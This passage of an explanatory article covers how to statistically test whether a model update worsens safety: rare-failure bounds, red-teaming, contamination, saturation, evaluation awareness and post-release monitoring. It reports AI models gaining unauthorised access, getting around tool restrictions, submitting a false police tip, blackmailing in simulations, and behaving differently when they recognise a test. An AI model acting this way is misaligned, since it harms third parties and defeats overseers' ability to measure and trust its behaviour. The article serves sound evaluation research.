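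Keeping the old model as a backup for requests that the new one handles worse is hard, because those requests must be identified in advance. Sheng and Lu tried to predict which correct answers would become wrong after an update, using signals such as the new model's confidence, but no signal worked best for every task and update. In three trials they sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version, and only one trial gave a clear gain in accuracy, of 1.8 points.

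### Severe failures too rare for 2,000 prompts

Suppose neither version gave an answer of the worst kind, such as working instructions for a nerve agent, to any of the 2,000 prompts. If the true rate of such answers is p, the chance of seeing none in 2,000 independent prompts is (1 − p)^2,000. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at the 95% level:

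(1 − p)^2,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / 2,000 = 0.15%

If a model gives no harmful answers to n test prompts, the 95% upper limit on its rate of harmful answers is about 3 / n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 2,000 prompts, the limit is 0.15%. At that rate, a model that receives a million harmful requests a month would give 1,500 harmful answers. If only 100 of the prompts ask about chemical weapons, the limit for requests of that kind is about 3%.

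| True rate of severe failures | Chance that 2,000 prompts show none | Failures per million requests | Prompts without a failure needed to rule the rate out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 14% | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 82% | 100 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 98% | 10 | 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 99.8% | 1 | 3 million |

If an update made severe failures ten times as common, raising the rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, there would still be about an 80% chance that neither version produced one on the benchmark. Even if measured perfectly, the increase would be less than 0.01 percentage points, far inside a 1-point margin. Bayesian methods do not help much, because if the candidate produced no severe failures, the Bayes factor favoring the lower rate over the higher one would be only 1.2.

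Developers find behaviour at rates like these. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's monitoring found that the model got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its completions and was clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002%. A benchmark of 2,000 responses would probably contain no examples of either behaviour.

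A rate also depends heavily on what the developer counts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. The company found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, a rate of roughly 1 in 47,000. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that this search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe, but many of those transcripts came from other kinds of work, so a rate of four in 481 million would badly understate the risk in the setting where the failures happened. All four cases came from evaluations built by the same partner, with the usual safeguards against cyberattacks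 switched off.

Expert attack testing, or *red-teaming*, suits rare failures better than adding more benchmark prompts. The experts search for ways to make the model fail instead of sampling typical requests, and one success proves that the failure is possible. They also imitate attackers who keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To compare two versions, the developer can give the same experts equal time with each, in random order and without saying which is which, and record how long the first success takes. A search that finds nothing doesn't establish a failure rate, because the result depends on the experts' skill.

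### When the benchmark loses its meaning between versions

A benchmark can understate how often a model behaves unsafely in real use. If it understates both versions' unsafe rates by the same number of points, the error cancels in the comparison. The trouble comes when an update changes the size of the error:

expected measured difference = δ + candidate's bias − incumbent's bias

where each bias is the version's expected unsafe rate on the benchmark minus its rate in real use.

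#### Training on the test

If the candidate's training data included the benchmark's prompts, it may have learned to refuse those 2,000 requests without getting better at refusing new ones. Developers call this *contamination*, and it can happen by accident when the prompts are available online. One defence is to keep prompts secret. The AILuminate benchmark mixes public and private prompts to prevent gaming, according to Vanschoren's *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre.

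The developer can also check for contamination by running both versions on 2,000 new prompts written to the same specification. Suppose the candidate is 0.4 points worse on the old prompts but 2 points worse on the new ones. The gap of 1.6 points is nearly three standard errors, so chance probably doesn't explain it. If the new prompts were merely harder, the incumbent should have done worse on them too, so its scores help to distinguish contamination from harder prompts.

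#### Saturation

A benchmark is *saturated* when nearly every new version gets a nearly perfect score. The comparison then lacks assay sensitivity, the ability to distinguish a safer model from a less safe one, so a pass becomes almost automatic. The best-known tests tend to become saturated because developers work on the failures those tests expose.

Anthropic's blackmail tests are an example. In earlier simulations, leading models took harmful actions in scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. A follow-up on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reports substantial progress since then on the original blackmail tests, but new simulated scenarios revealed other harmful behaviour, including altering records, hiding a change to a program and mislabelling a transcript. A candidate compared with its predecessor only on the old scenarios could easily pass despite being worse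 on the new ones. The developer should keep adding scenarios and give most weight to those that at least one recent version still fails.

#### Models that recognise a test

Some models can tell when they are being tested, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5. According to the company's explanation, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the model had often written in all three of the set's scenarios that it was probably being tested. Anthropic expected that the model also recognised the tests without saying so, and therefore did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in real situations.

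Anthropic measured how Claude Opus 4.6's behaviour changed when the model suspected it was being tested. According to Upstox, the company found a "moderate effect", with the model generally complying more with safety expectations. Anthropic did not think this was hiding important problems, because it had improved its tests and also used evidence from pilot deployments and from tools that examine a model's internal workings. This reasoning is fair because the extra evidence does not come from the benchmark, but it is weaker for rare failures, which a short pilot could miss.

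A small calculation shows how recognition can distort a comparison. Suppose a model always behaves safely when it recognises a test. Then:

measured unsafe rate = (1 − share of tests recognised) × unsafe rate in real use

An incumbent that recognises 20% of the tests and has a real unsafe rate of 2.5% will score 2.0%, while a candidate that recognises 50% and has a real rate of 4.8% will score 2.4%. These are the scores in the running example, but the true regression is 2.3 points instead of 0.4. A capability update could plausibly produce such a shift, because a more capable model would also be better at spotting artificial scenarios.

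More prompts of the same kind make the mistake more likely. In a non-inferiority test at the 5% level with a 1-point margin, this candidate has about a 53% chance of passing with 2,000 prompts and a more than 99.9% chance with 20,000. The interval narrows around the wrong value, as it does with a grader that favours one version. A calibrated Bayes factor would lead to the same mistake, since calibration assumes that the data measure δ.

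Better evidence would come from prompts that a model cannot easily tell from real use, such as past conversations with personal details removed. The developer can also check how often each version mentions being tested, but one such check is not enough. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured. It says benchmark scores become "optimistic upper bounds" on safety.

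### Harm that no score counted

The 2,000 requests test whether a model refuses harmful tasks, but an AI agent can also cause harm while carrying out a harmless one. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of action that nobody had asked for: Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

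In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip claiming it might have seen someone near the scene. According to the report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police found the tip marked as spam and that investigators never received it.

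Anthropic considers the impact of the cases minimal and attributes most of them to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. They matter for a release test because the harm happened during automated testing but fell outside what the test was meant to measure. A model could refuse all 2,000 harmful requests and still send that tip. Vanschoren says more generally that fixed benchmarks may not catch unforeseen harms, and recommends red-teaming and continuous monitoring after release.

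An incident alone cannot show whether a new version is worse than the last one. To find out, the developer can rebuild the situation on an isolated copy of the website, create many variants of the situation, and run both versions on them. The variants of each incident then form a new slice of the benchmark.

#### Varying the setting

The rate of such actions can be very high in one setting and negligible in another. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on a hacking exercise it had given to Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately enabled internet access and that the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations.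 That is a rate of 21%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 35% if the runs are treated as independent, and it applies only to this exercise under these conditions. Gringras's scaffolding study found smaller but still important differences when only the software around a model changed.

Developers should therefore repeat the comparison in the main settings where people will use the model, including long tasks, tools and internet access. New settings can also expose a weakness that both versions share, which a non-inferiority test against the predecessor cannot reveal. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes Anthropic's finding that, in newly developed tests, both Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more open to harmful misuse when operating a computer through its graphical interface. The models had knowingly supported, in small ways, work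 towards chemical weapons.

#### Watching the model after release

Monitoring covers real requests in real settings, and a gradual launch allows a fair comparison with the predecessor because requests are assigned to the two models at random. If the developer sends a random 5% of a million monthly harmful requests to the candidate, it receives 50,000, which is 25 times as many as on the benchmark. A severe failure that happens once in 10,000 requests would occur about five times. If the monitor catches 80% of such failures, it has a 98% chance of catching at least one. But the launch exposes real people to these failures, so the benchmark has to come first.

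Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 lists several sources of evidence from actual use, including automated monitoring of how its staff use the coding tool Claude Code and ways for outside users to report problems. But monitoring can be slow. Bot Mutiny, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic did not discover the false tip until 28 September, 72 days after the model submitted it. A developer that plans to withdraw a bad model within days should check how long it took to find past failures. Bot Mutiny also quotes Conrad Stosz, of the AI oversight lab Transluce, who welcomed Anthropic's voluntary disclosure but thought it underscored the need for credible outside verification.

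### What a limited test still catches

The formal test is still worth running despite these gaps, because without it many developers would just try both versions on a few dozen prompts, which leaves the same gaps and adds far more random error. Suppose an update raises the unsafe rate from 2% to 5%, with the candidate alone failing on 3.7% of prompts and the incumbent alone on 0.7%. On 50 prompts, the candidate would look no worse than the incumbent about a quarter of the time. On 2,000 prompts, it would almost never pass a non-inferiority test with a 1-point margin.

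Even a small set of scenarios can expose a large loss of safety. Gautam and colleagues used their eight Norwegian scenarios to compare safety-trained models with copies whose refusals had been removed. With a capable auditor and grader, a randomly chosen run of the safety-trained model scored higher than a run of the altered copy at least 98% of the time, for each of three model sizes. Removing refusals altogether is a much cruder change than a typical update, so this result doesn't show whether the scenarios can detect a 1-point regression.

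A failed test is also more trustworthy than a passed one. Contamination, saturation and recognition usually make a candidate look safer than it is, so a candidate that still looks clearly worse probably has a real problem. A pass supports a narrower claim. Gautam and colleagues rule out using their scores to claim universal safety or complete coverage of hazards. For the running example, a release note could state that on single harmful requests without tools, the candidate's unsafe rate is at most 1.08 points above the incumbent's (the upper end of the 95% interval), and then list the settings that nobody tested.
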